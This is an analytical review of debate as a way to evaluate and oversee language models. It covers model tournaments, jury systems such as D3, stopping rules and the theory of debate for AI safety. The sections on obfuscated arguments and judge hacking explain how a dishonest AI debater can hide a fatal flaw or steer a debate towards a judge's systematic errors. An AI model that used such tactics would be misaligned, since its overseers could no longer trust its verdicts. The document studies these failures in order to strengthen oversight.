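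Cao and Zhao don't report what their debates cost. They accept that debates require more computation than answering the questions, but expect them to be cheaper than writing new benchmarks. Their results contained only one marginal cycle, so they suggest placing a new model by binary search. It first debates a model from the middle of the ranking, then a stronger one if it wins or a weaker one if it loses. With 11 models already ranked, it would need about four opponents.

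### What a win measures

The central objection to all these systems is that they measure skill in argument rather than skill in the task. Cao and Zhao's results support this objection. When Mistral 7B defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, it won only 10% of the debates, and Llama 3.1 8B won 22% in the same position. Cao and Zhao correctly take Mistral's result as a sign that the method recognises the stronger model, but it also means that the judge preferred another answer to the official one in 90% of those debates. The judge was following its instructions, which included "You do not need to determine the correct answer yourself".

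Moniri and colleagues reply that people look for persuasiveness in a chatbot, and that voters on Chatbot Arena also choose the answer that convinces them. They limit their claim to general conversational ability and concede that a weak judge may reward a model for seeming factual. The main reason GPT-4 gave for its verdicts was most often clarity or coherence. This reply is reasonable for ranking chatbots, but someone choosing a coding agent needs to know whether its code works.

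Cao and Zhao argue that rhetoric without substance stops working as questions get harder. They ran a second tournament on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions, but they report only win rates between models, which do not show how often the official answer won. They also point out that the best debaters were mostly the most accurate models, but where an answer key exists, an accuracy test gives nearly the same ranking for less money.

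Other studies did find a link between winning debates and correct answers. In a tournament among 20 debaters, Khan and colleagues found that models had higher Elo ratings when defending the correct answer, and that this advantage was larger for more persuasive models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a small positive relationship between a model's ability to win debates and how well its debates helped a judge find the right answer. Both studies used questions about a text that the judge could not see.

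These findings are compatible with Mistral's losses. Khan and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy in debates between copies of the same model, where both sides are equally skilful and having the correct answer can decide the debate. A ranking tournament deliberately matches unequal agents, and a large enough difference in skill can outweigh the advantage of being right.

Auto-Arena partly avoids the problem because its debates begin with an attempt at a task. In one debate, Yi-34B miscounted the ways to arrange the letters of "LETTER". Claude 3 Haiku identified the errors and asked about "BANANA", and Yi-34B repeated one of them, which exposed a real weakness. In another, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku both solved a problem about infinite series. Judges who saw only the answers called a tie, but after the debate they preferred GPT-4 Turbo for its fuller explanation. The second verdict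 is an improvement only if the user wants an explanation as well as the solution.

The evidence also comes from language models answering in text, while agents often have to take actions. For example, a debate about homework cannot show whether an agent can repair a checkout page. AgentBeats supports other kinds of assessment for such cases. In its security example, the agent under test looks for a vulnerability and returns the steps to reproduce it, which the evaluating agent then runs.

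### How model judges rate debate speeches

Even as a test of argument, a debate ranking is only useful if the judge recognises good arguments. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models as judges of 631 opening speeches of about 600 words each. Human experts wrote 152 of the speeches, and older automated systems produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it supported its side.

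Some models agreed with individual human raters as well as the raters agreed with one another, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed with them slightly more. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly. Greater general ability did not guarantee better judging, as OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did worse than expected. The stronger judges put the speeches in roughly the same order as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than the human raters did. Because it was harsher towards some kinds of speech than others, it could rank debaters incorrectly, which a uniformly harsh judge need not do.

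The best judge models also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. This could mean that GPT-4.1 writes better speeches, or that models favour the way other models write. The study covers only single opening speeches, so it does not show whether a judge can follow an exchange of rebuttals.

Whole debates appear to be harder to judge. *Debatrix*, a judging system from 2024, analyses a debate speech by speech on several criteria, and its verdicts matched the actual outcomes better than when a model was asked directly for a winner. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) used Debatrix and professional human reviewers to rank models and people, including ten experienced debaters, in 200 debates. The best version of the debating system being tested performed at about the human level.

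### What the controls remove

Swapping sides cancels any advantage of arguing a particular side. In the design of Moniri and colleagues, it also cancels the effect of speaking first, but it cannot separate the two effects. Separating them would take four debates per topic, with each model arguing each side in each speaking position. For 25 topics, that would raise the number of debates per pair from 50 to 100. Auto-Arena assigns no sides and randomises which candidate starts.

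Moniri and colleagues argue that this symmetry makes the contest fair however weak the judge is. That holds for biases towards a side or a position, but swapping cannot remove length bias or self-preference, because they favour the same model in both debates.

Hiding the debaters' names behind labels such as "side 1" or "assistant A" helps only a little, because judges may still recognise a model by its style. GPT-4 came first in the tournament it judged, but this does not seem to depend on self-preference, because it also beat Llama-2-13b on 21 topics to none when Llama-3-70b was the judge. GPT-4o came fifth in Cao and Zhao's debates, even though it judged them and was third in accuracy. Auto-Arena's rule against judges from the candidates' families is a stronger safeguard than hiding names. Its examiner can also be a contestant, so to check whether this affected the results, Zhao and colleagues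 had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku each write 30 maths questions. GPT-4 Turbo won clearly on both sets.

Using several judges shows whether a ranking depends on which model is the judge. Cao and Zhao repeated a tournament among four debaters with seven different judges, and six produced the same order. But the weaker judges separated the debaters less clearly. With GPT-4o as judge, the best debater won 215 of its 300 debates and the worst won 68. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 167 and 127, so a developer using the cheaper judge would need more debates to detect the same difference between debaters.

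The seventh judge, Mistral 7B, gave each of the four debaters about 150 wins. It repeatedly failed to return a verdict in the required format, and the software then recorded a win for whichever model was defending the official answer. Because every debater defended equally often, these default wins made the four look equally good. Recording failed verdicts as missing would have revealed the fault.

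## Advocates arguing for two finished answers

When agents debate each other, one that argues well can win with worse work. A developer can avoid this by having other models argue for the agents' finished outputs. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) describes such a system and compares its accuracy and token use with those of a single judge.

In D3, two advocates each defend one of two answers to a question. A judge gives each side 1 to 20 points on six criteria, including accuracy, clarity and how well it addresses the opponent's points. Jurors then vote for an answer. All jurors are the same model with different personas, such as a retired ethics professor, a business owner and a social worker.

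*Adversarial Multi-Agent Evaluation of Large Language Models through Iterative Debates* (Bandi, Bandi and Harrasse, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes the prompts. Under one prompt, an advocate must write a "fierce defense" of at most 100 words and is encouraged to use rhetoric. An advocate must defend its answer even when the other is better, so the jurors always read a case for the worse answer too.

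### One round or several

The one-round protocol works as follows:

1. Three advocates for each answer write their defences in parallel.
2. A model merges the three defences of each answer into one.
3. The jurors read both merged defences and vote.
4. The answer with more votes wins, and the judge's scores break any tie.

The advocates do not rebut each other, so this is closer to two opening statements than to a full debate. The 2024 version had no jury at this stage, and the answer that the judge scored higher won.

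In the multi-round protocol, each answer has one advocate. In every round, both advocates write an argument, and the judge scores them and gives feedback they can use in the next round. The debate ends when the scores settle, the token budget runs out or the debate reaches the maximum number of rounds. The jurors then vote on the whole transcript.

That transcript contains the judge's scores and feedback, so the jurors know before they vote which side the judge preferred. Brown and colleagues found that judges often defer to a note about someone else's verdict, so five jurors who vote for the same answer may partly be repeating the judge's opinion.

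In the 2024 version, a debate stopped once the same side had led for two rounds in a row, or after four rounds. This is a weak test, because a judge that picked the leader at random would meet it after two rounds half the time. The 2026 version checks whether the scores have converged, which happened by the second round in 58% of its debates.

### ChatEval, a panel without advocates

D3's closest competitor in its main comparison is *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which uses a panel of judges that discuss the answers among themselves. Each judge has a persona but no side to defend. The judges take turns commenting on the two answers, then decide by majority vote, or by averaging their scores if the task calls for scores.

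Chan and colleagues tested ChatEval on 80 questions with answers from two chatbots. GPT-4 alone matched the majority of three human annotators on 61.3% of the questions, and a panel of two GPT-4 judges matched it on 63.8%, a difference of two questions. With the weaker GPT-3.5, a single judge matched the majority on 53.8% and a panel on 60.0%, a difference of five questions. When both GPT-3.5 judges had the same role description, the panel scored only 53.8%. Longer discussions did not help.

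On a second task, rating chatbot replies, discussion raised GPT-4's average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.658 to 0.684. But the correlation for groundedness (a reply's use of the supplied facts) fell from 0.774 to 0.722.

### Accuracy and cost on MT-Bench

Harrasse and colleagues compared the systems on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part chat questions with human votes on pairs of answers.

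| Method | Agreement with people | Tokens | Tokens relative to a single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 850 | 1 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 2,800 | 3.3 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 3,050 | 3.6 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3% | 4,650 | 5.5 |

The baseline is a single judge that reads both answers and picks one, so D3's lead cannot come from switching from scoring answers to choosing between them.

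Harrasse and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, the measure that Huang and Zhou used for paper reviews. Its formula is

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people chose independently, each with its own usual frequencies. If both pick each side half the time, pₑ is 0.5. An agreement of 72.5% then gives a kappa of 0.45, and 86.3% gives 0.73.

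The one-round protocol seems to use tokens more efficiently. It beats ChatEval by 6.9 points with 9% more tokens, while the multi-round protocol adds only 1.2 points with another 52%. The advantage over ChatEval depends heavily on the model, and was only 0.8 points with Llama-3-70B. The models tested are old, and D3's lead may differ with current ones.

In their conclusion, Harrasse and colleagues say the multi-round protocol uses 4.65 times as many tokens as a single judge, but 4,650 tokens divided by 850 is about 5.5. The 4.65 may come from dividing by 1,000 instead. For the one-round protocol they give "roughly four times", which is close to the 3.6 from the table.

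Even these ratios may be too low. With a jury of five, the one-round protocol needs at least 13 model calls: six for the advocates, two for merging their defences and five for the jurors. The reported total averages only 235 tokens per call, although the single judge used 850 and the advocates' prompts in the 2024 version also contain both answers. The token counts probably leave out some of the text that D3 sends to the model repeatedly. Measuring the cost on a few debates would be safer than relying on the table.

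The 72.5% baseline also looks low. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a single GPT-4 judge agreed with people 85% of the time when neither called a tie, about as often as D3 does. Two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The 85% is the closer comparison because the 2024 version of D3 recorded a winner for every pair. But it is inflated, because it excludes pairs where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers, which were counted as ties.

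Part of the difference could come from the choice of answer pairs. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to almost 100% for very unequal ones. A better prompt for the single judge might also have reduced D3's lead. In the 2024 version, the prompt included the instruction "Don't overthink!" and required the judge to score how well each answer addressed its opponent's points, although neither answer was written as a reply to the other.

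### Whether the arguments or the jury helped

D3 adds both arguments and extra judges, and either could explain why it does better than a single judge. Harrasse and colleagues report that their ablations, which remove parts of the system to see how much each one matters, isolate the contribution of debate.

The ablations do not support that conclusion. A single juror without a persona scored 72.5%, the same as the single judge with no debate, and most of the gain came from using five jurors. Harrasse and colleagues do not say whether the lone juror read the advocates' arguments. If it did, the arguments did not help a single reader, though they might still have helped a jury. Otherwise, the larger jury may have gained from the arguments, the extra votes or both. No configuration has a jury without advocates, so the ablations cannot show how much the debate contributed.

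The missing control would be five jurors who read only the two answers. At 850 tokens each, they would use 4,250 tokens, slightly less than the multi-round protocol. Auto-Arena included a similar control, and the debates improved its ranking only slightly.

Voting alone probably did not produce the whole gain. Harrasse and colleagues report 89.5% agreement between personas. If this is how often two jurors choose the same answer, the five jurors disagree too rarely for a majority vote to correct many mistakes, and the vote can be at most 7 points more accurate than the average juror. For the jury to reach 86.3%, the average juror would then need to be right at least 79% of the time, well above 72.5%. The personas, the arguments or the judge's feedback would have to account for that difference, but the agreement figure does not show which.

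Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, separate the effect of adding judges from the effect of discussion. They compared one judge, a majority vote of seven copies of the same model, and a discussion of up to ten rounds among the seven. The test covered six benchmarks for judges, with three or four models per benchmark, making 22 combinations.

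Discussion beat the vote in 15 of the 22 combinations, lost in six and tied in one. On average, voting added 1.2 points to a single judge's accuracy, and discussion added another 0.3. The strongest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained more, 1.4 points from voting and 2.1 from discussion. Discussion scored 7.8 points below the vote with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of reasoning problems. Many of the differences are within the margins of error, and all the models are now old.

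The discussions also removed most of the disagreement among the judges. On one benchmark, the seven judges were either all right or all wrong in most cases by the second round. Developers can use split votes to find cases that need a person's attention, but not if the judges talk until they agree, so it makes sense to record each judge's vote before any discussion.

The judges in Hu and colleagues' study were not assigned sides to argue for, so the results apply more directly to ChatEval than to D3. The results also show that a larger panel can improve accuracy without any exchange of arguments, a possibility that D3's ablation does not rule out.

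### What the theorems assume

Harrasse and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that longer debates lead to the right verdict. They model the gap δ between the two sides' scores as a random number between 0 and 1 with a Beta distribution. After r rounds, in w of which the gap grew,

δᵣ ~ Beta(α + w, β + r − w),

where α and β set the starting point. The mean is (α + w) / (α + β + r).

The theorem states that if this mean tends to some value Δ above zero, the gap itself also tends to Δ. The proof uses the variance of the distribution, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the gap lies at least d from its mean is at most the variance divided by d², so that chance goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

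The mathematics is sound, but the theorem does not show that the debate finds the better answer. Harrasse and colleagues call Δ the "true difference" between the answers and conclude that the probability of ranking them wrongly vanishes. Their conclusion assumes that the judge's scores tend towards the truth, which is what the debate is supposed to achieve.

For example, suppose a judge prefers the longer of two answers, which is wrong, and the gap in its favour grows in 8 of the first 10 rounds. With α and β both set to 1, the model's expected gap is 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the same pattern continues for 100 rounds, the expected gap is 0.79 and the standard deviation falls to 0.04, so the extra rounds only make the wrong result look more certain.

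The gap can also grow for reasons unrelated to quality. The 2024 version prompts the judge to give feedback that leads to "more divergent scores in future rounds". Most D3 debates also settle by the second round, so a result about what happens after very many rounds has little relevance to them.

According to a second theorem, extra advocates widen the expected gap between a better and a worse answer. The theorem assumes that the merged defence is as good as the best individual one, and that the better answer gains at least as much from the extra attempts as the worse one. The second assumption is often false, because extra advocates can help the worse answer more by giving it more chances to find a convincing defence. Suppose every defence of the better answer scores 80 points, while a defence of the worse one scores 80 half the time and 40 otherwise. With one advocate each, the average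 gap is 20 points. With three each, the worse answer gets at least one 80-point defence seven times out of eight, so its average rises to 75 and the gap shrinks to 5.

### When to stop a debate

Rules for stopping a debate early have the same problem. Scores can settle on the wrong answer as easily as on the right one, so stopping once they settle saves money but does not show that the verdict is correct.

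Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested a more careful rule on group discussions in which three models answer a question together. After each round, a judge rates the agreement between the models with a score s from 0 to 1. A program then adds

log(f₁(s) / f₀(s))

to a running total. Here f₁ describes the scores seen when a discussion ends in a correct answer, and f₀ describes those seen when it ends in a wrong one. Morandi estimated both from 40 questions with known answers. For a target error rate of 5% in each direction, the discussion stops when the total reaches 2.94 or −2.94. In one simulated setting, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the discussion at once, while a score of 0.70 adds 2.14, so another round is needed.

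The rule worked on school maths problems. It ended 98% of the discussions after one round and used about 4 model calls per question, compared with 15 for a fixed five-round discussion. Accuracy was 97% instead of 99%, a difference within the margin of error for 200 questions. On multiple-choice exam questions, almost every discussion ran to the limit of eight rounds and used 32 calls. The judge's scores there did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, averaging 0.95 when the final answer was wrong and 0.93 when it was right. A developer could have seen this in the 40 calibration questions before paying for the full run.

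Morandi used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are much newer than the models in the D3 experiments. With these models, five rounds of discussion did no better than a simple vote among the three first answers, and the vote took a fifth as many calls. Both methods scored 99.0% on the maths problems. On the exam questions, discussion scored 93.8% and the vote 94.4%. Scores this high left little room for discussion to help.

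In a simulation, Morandi also tried stopping when the agreement score changed by no more than 0.05 between rounds, a rule that resembles D3's. Its decisions were right 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. This is only weak evidence against D3, because the simulation drew each round's score independently, so a small change carried no information. In a real debate, each round builds on the last. A more direct test would let some D3 debates run to the maximum number of rounds and count how often the verdict changes after the point where the rule would have stopped them.

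Hu and colleagues made that kind of comparison for their discussions. Their rule counts how many of the seven judges are right on each question in a benchmark, and ends the discussions when the distribution of those counts barely changes for two rounds in a row. It ended them after 2 to 8 of the 10 rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one point. Because the rule depends on which judges are right, a developer can't use it to decide when to end a debate on a new question, but could use it on a labelled sample to choose a fixed number of rounds.

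Evaluators can also skip the debate on easy cases. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji argue that debating every question wastes tokens and can overturn a single model's correct answers. *SELENE* (2026) starts a debate only when the models disagree or when a model's stated confidence does not match the probability it assigns to its answer. The full method used nearly 50% fewer tokens and was more accurate. However, it also replaces the single judge's verdict with a weighted combination of several, so the gain in accuracy may not come from skipping debates.

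## The theory of debate as a way to oversee stronger AI

In the tournaments and in D3, a judge could have decided by reading the outputs, without a debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate for harder cases, where the judge cannot tell whether an answer is right even after reading it. They asked which questions a limited judge could settle correctly by hearing two strong debaters. Later theorists have asked how strong the debaters need to be, how much the judge has to read and what happens when the judge makes mistakes.

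### The 2018 proposal

In the 2018 version of debate, both agents state an answer and then argue before a human judge. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so neither has a reason to overlook the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues meant the game mainly for training, in which agents play against copies of themselves, as Go programs do. A trained agent can then answer without a debate.

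Irving and colleagues' central premise is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they accept that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting. If it does, each agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can.

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. In an example from "AI safety via debate", Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Neither lists the beaches or the weather. The debate continues until one side has no further reply, because a judge who stopped as soon as the answer seemed obvious might never hear about the passport.

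Counting prime numbers shows how one line of argument can settle a large question. There are six primes from 0 to 15: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. In each round, she splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong.

| Round | Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | True counts | Bob picks |
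|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The counts for the two halves must add up to the previous count, so if the total is false, Alice must give a false count for at least one half. The claims form a tree, and Bob leads the judge down one branch to a leaf, a claim small enough to check directly. Here the leaf is the claim that 15 is prime, and Alice loses when the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5. The judge has checked four sums and tested one number out of 16. For the roughly one billion numbers below 2³⁰, the debate would take 30 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

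*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a code review debate that narrows in a similar way. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the proposer traces the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a software library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

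### What a limited judge can decide

To make the idea exact, Irving and colleagues replace the person with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. They compare what H can decide with different amounts of help. In the table, q is the question, x is a statement from Alice, who argues for "yes", and y is a reply from Bob.

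| What the judge receives | When the answer is "yes" | Problems it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) is true | P |
| One statement from Alice | Some x makes H(q, x) true | NP |
| A statement and a reply | Some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y | Σ₂P |
| Many alternating turns | Alice has a winning answer to every reply | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns, and counting the primes up to a very large number. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play produces the right answer. Irving and colleagues place direct judging in the second row, where one agent gives an answer with supporting evidence and the judge checks it.

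The result depends on optimal debaters with unlimited computing power and on a judge who is never wrong about the final claim in a debate. The judge also needs reliable access to whatever that claim is about. Two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only", and they don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. Their comparison with Go is also limited because few problems take the form of a two-player zero-sum game, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges.

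### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the false count. For a large enough range, working this out takes more computation than any real debater has. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* how a dishonest debater can exploit this. In debates they ran between people on physics questions, such as one about icebergs, the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They called this an obfuscated argument.

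Suppose a proposer defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, supports each of those with ten more, and supports each of those with another ten. The argument has 1,000 claims at the lowest level, and one of them is false. Both debaters know from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which of these claims is false. The critic has to guess among ten claims at each of three levels, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the false one. In the other 999 of every 1,000 debates, on average, the judge checks a true claim and sides with the proposer.

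Giving the critic the benefit of the doubt doesn't solve the problem. An honest proposer may also need 1,000 leaves, and a dishonest critic can insist that one of them must be wrong. The judge sees nearly the same debate whether the proposer or the critic is the dishonest one.

Checking more leaves at random helps only if many are false. If one leaf in 1,000 is false, checking 100 finds it 10% of the time. If the conclusion could be wrong only when at least 100 of the leaves were false, 20 random checks would find a false one about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small, or robust enough to survive a few errors.

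For example, a known test quickly shows that the 617-digit number RSA-2048 is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always say which one could use that ability to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof of the test. They found no equally clear warning sign in the physics arguments.

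They also describe how to build such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It defends the answer with this subclaim, then defends the subclaim in the same way. If the chances are independent, ten successive subclaims are all false only about once in 1,024 attempts. The debater therefore almost always ends up defending something true, without learning which step was invalid.

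Honest arguments also become less convincing as small doubts add up. Two of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out had about 30 claims each, even with less than half of the argument tree expanded. If a conclusion needs 30 independent claims and the judge is 99% sure of each, it can be only 74% sure of the conclusion.

This evidence comes from human debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it suggests that AI debaters may find the strategy too, but whether that happens in training is an open empirical question.

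### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater work within a time limit. The first debater's payoff is the probability p that the judge accepts its answer, and the second debater's is 1 − p. If a problem has a doubly-efficient protocol, the debater with the correct answer can always get the larger expected payoff within its time limit, even if its opponent has no limit.

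These protocols avoid obfuscation because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that a person could check, instead of descending through a tree. In the example with 1,000 leaves, the critic can then read all of them and point to the false one, and the judge checks only that leaf.

The drawback is the length of the argument. For a code change, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A polynomial limit on the argument's length doesn't guarantee that this is practical. If the length grows with the cube of the question's length, a question with 1,000 parts needs a billion steps. The theorem also doesn't help when a model can answer correctly from experience but the only argument a person could follow is too long to write.

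Barnes and Christiano had also objected earlier that, given enough computing power to go through every step, the debaters could write out their proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for flaws. Debate would then save human reading time but might not find more errors than the checker.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to keep the short debates of 2018 without requiring the critic to find a hidden flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true.

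1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and lists subclaims that would settle the question.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. If they imply a different estimate from the one he gave before, Alice gains when she predicted the direction of the change and loses when she got it wrong.
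4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities, and Alice's reward depends on how far his estimate was from it.

In the example with ten subclaims, one of them false, Bob can now say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being it. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw the same way at the next level, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she now earns almost nothing from an obfuscated argument that used to win 999 debates out of 1,000.

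The same tactic also works against some honest arguments. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, a dishonest Bob can claim that exactly one is false. Alice knows he is wrong about the conclusion, but she can show only a small error in his answer to each subclaim. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small doubts about its parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

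If a conclusion depends on all ten of its subclaims, ρ = 10, and Bob can make the conclusion certainly false by doubting each subclaim by 10%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies support a drug. Suppose 40 of 60 studies support it. To remove the majority, a critic has to overturn 10 of the 40. If the 10 are chosen at random, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being overturned, so a doubt of 25% about each is enough to change the conclusion with certainty, and ρ = 4. The value stays at 4 for 600 or 6,000 studies in the same proportion, while an argument whose steps are all essential becomes less stable with each added step.

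The main theorem has two parts, where d is the number of levels in the argument:

- An honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, provided that her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim correctly.
- Against any Alice, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small error. This part does not need stability.

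When an argument is unstable, the protocol therefore tends to wrongly reject it rather than wrongly accept it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer failure, but it could make the method useless for mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. They suggest requiring proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and keeping prover-estimator debate for empirical claims.

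A second theorem covers the end of training. If Alice settles on the strategy that is best for her when Bob responds as well as he can, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, but the premises are strict. For ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and d = 3, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers only if stability and Alice's ability to answer the subclaims each fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, or about 4 in 100,000.

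The amount of computation required is also uncertain. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, a critic who guesses finds a single hidden flaw once in 1,000 (10³) debates. With ρ = 4, prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after a number of debates proportional to 64 (4³). But the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level, and this factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten. This is only an upper bound, but the theorem's saving in debates is largest when q is large, which is also when its limit on Bob's computation is weakest.

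The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will produce him. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the right answers, and obtaining those answers would take exponential computing power. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem. That definition used probabilities conditional on other subclaims. The July 2026 version corrects the error by limiting changes in each subclaim's overall probability instead. Accounts of the protocol written before the correction may rely on a guarantee that did not hold.

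### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge might still need more time than any person has. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore count the bits of the question and the debate that a judge has to read. They call the smallest number that suffices for a problem its debate query complexity.

Their method treats a computation as a circuit of m gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge needs log₂ m bits to read which gate Bob means, then reads three more, the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

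log₂ m + 3.

A circuit with a million gates requires 20 + 3, or 23 bits, and one with a trillion gates requires 43.

The same method works when the judge's own decision takes a long computation. Alice can write out that computation too, and Bob can point to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, for an input of n bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of fixed advice for each input length. So the judge needs to read very little to decide any problem that an efficient debate can decide.

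They give the example of an input of one million bits, for which they say the judge needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem is. But 20 is the minimum for a problem that depends on every bit of the input, and the upper bound also depends on the judge's computation. If the judge's circuit grows with the square of the input length, the upper bound is 43 queries, and if it grows with the cube, the bound is 63. These are still small numbers, and choosing at random which bits to read would lower the minimum by at most about three queries.

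The theorem concerns only how much the judge reads. It assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, and Alice's written computation can be enormous. It also assumes that the debaters know the exact procedure the judge follows, which they don't when the judge is a language model. In a debate in ordinary language, a person may need to understand a good deal of background to make a single yes-or-no check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theorem suggests.

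*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses a measure closer to a person's workload, the number of times a protocol consults human judgement. It treats that judgement as an oracle that gives yes-or-no answers to the debaters and the judge, and looks for protocols that consult it rarely.

Another gap in the theory is how debaters learn to play the game. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that most earlier theory analyses a game with a known judge, although debate is meant as a training method. When the learning problem is stated precisely, adversarial debate is not always the best way to learn from a judge.

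### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

The 2018 theorem assumes a judge who is right about every leaf. In training, random mistakes matter less because they average out over many debates. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a debater can learn to steer the debate towards them.

Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate believes that 15 is prime but is right about the other 15 numbers. The judge is then 94% accurate, but Alice wins with the same false total as before. She counts 15 as the extra prime, and Bob can only follow the false counts down to 15, where the judge agrees with her. Because the judge settles the whole question by checking one leaf, a single wrong belief can decide the debate.

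Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) develop this concern in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. They argue, according to Carro and colleagues, that a judge has to be reliable on the worst claim debaters can reach, not just accurate on average. They also predict that a majority vote will preserve a bias the judges share. If five judges are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 99% of the time. But if all five hold the same false belief about the claim they are judging, the majority is wrong every time. Carro and colleagues saw shared errors persist in panels made up of copies of one model.

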